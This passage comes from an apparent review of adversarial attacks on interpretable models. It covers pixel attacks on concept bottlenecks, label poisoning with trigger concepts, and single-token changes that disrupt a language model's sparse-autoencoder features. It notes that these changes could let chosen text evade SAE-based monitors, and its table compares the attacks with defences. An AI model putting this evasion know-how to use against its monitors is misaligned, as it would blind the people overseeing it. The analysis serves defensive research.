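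An SAE computes its features only from the language model's activations, so the features can't change unless the activations do. The limit on active features causes some instability, because a tiny change can decide which of two nearly equal features fills the last slot, but this can't explain the loss of four features in five. Either the SAE strongly amplifies small changes, or the activations changed in ways the probes and summaries didn't detect. In the second case, some of the new features might correctly represent the odd token, and the change would be a sign of faithfulness. Kiourti and colleagues raised the same issue for attributions when they asked which inputs should have the same explanation.

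Li and colleagues conclude that SAEs may be unsuitable for monitoring language models. Their results support this when the monitor relies on particular features and someone can choose the text to evade it. The results are weaker evidence against using SAEs to study a model on ordinary text, although the synonym result suggests caution there too.

### Comparing the attacks

The attacks require different kinds of access, and the evidence for them differs in quality.

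| What the adversary alters | What stays fixed | Evidence for the attack | Best-tested defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, to change a bottleneck's concepts | the predicted class | 62–67% of targeted concepts erased after joint training | RCL: 1–23% erased with hybrid training, but more errors on unaltered birds |
| Concept and class labels in 2–10% of the training examples | the images, and most of the ordinary accuracy | 24–93% success when testers write the trigger into the concept scores | ConceptGuard: 9–17% success in the main test, with a guarantee for only a few trigger concepts |
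| Concept scores, to change the class | the model | calculated distances and two photographs | SPECTRA, without a test by an informed adversary |
| One token, to change an SAE's features | the model's summary of the text, in at least 95% of cases | 15–26% of the most active features remain | none tested |

RCL has the strongest support, because it was tested against attacks on the defended model's actual inputs. A hospital that controls its training data but accepts images from outside would have most reason to consider it. ConceptGuard is for the opposite case, where outsiders supply the labels, and it doesn't stop anyone from altering an X-ray. An owner who faces both threats can't add the two success rates, because nobody has tested the defences together, and dividing the concepts among several classifiers might make some of them easier to mislead.
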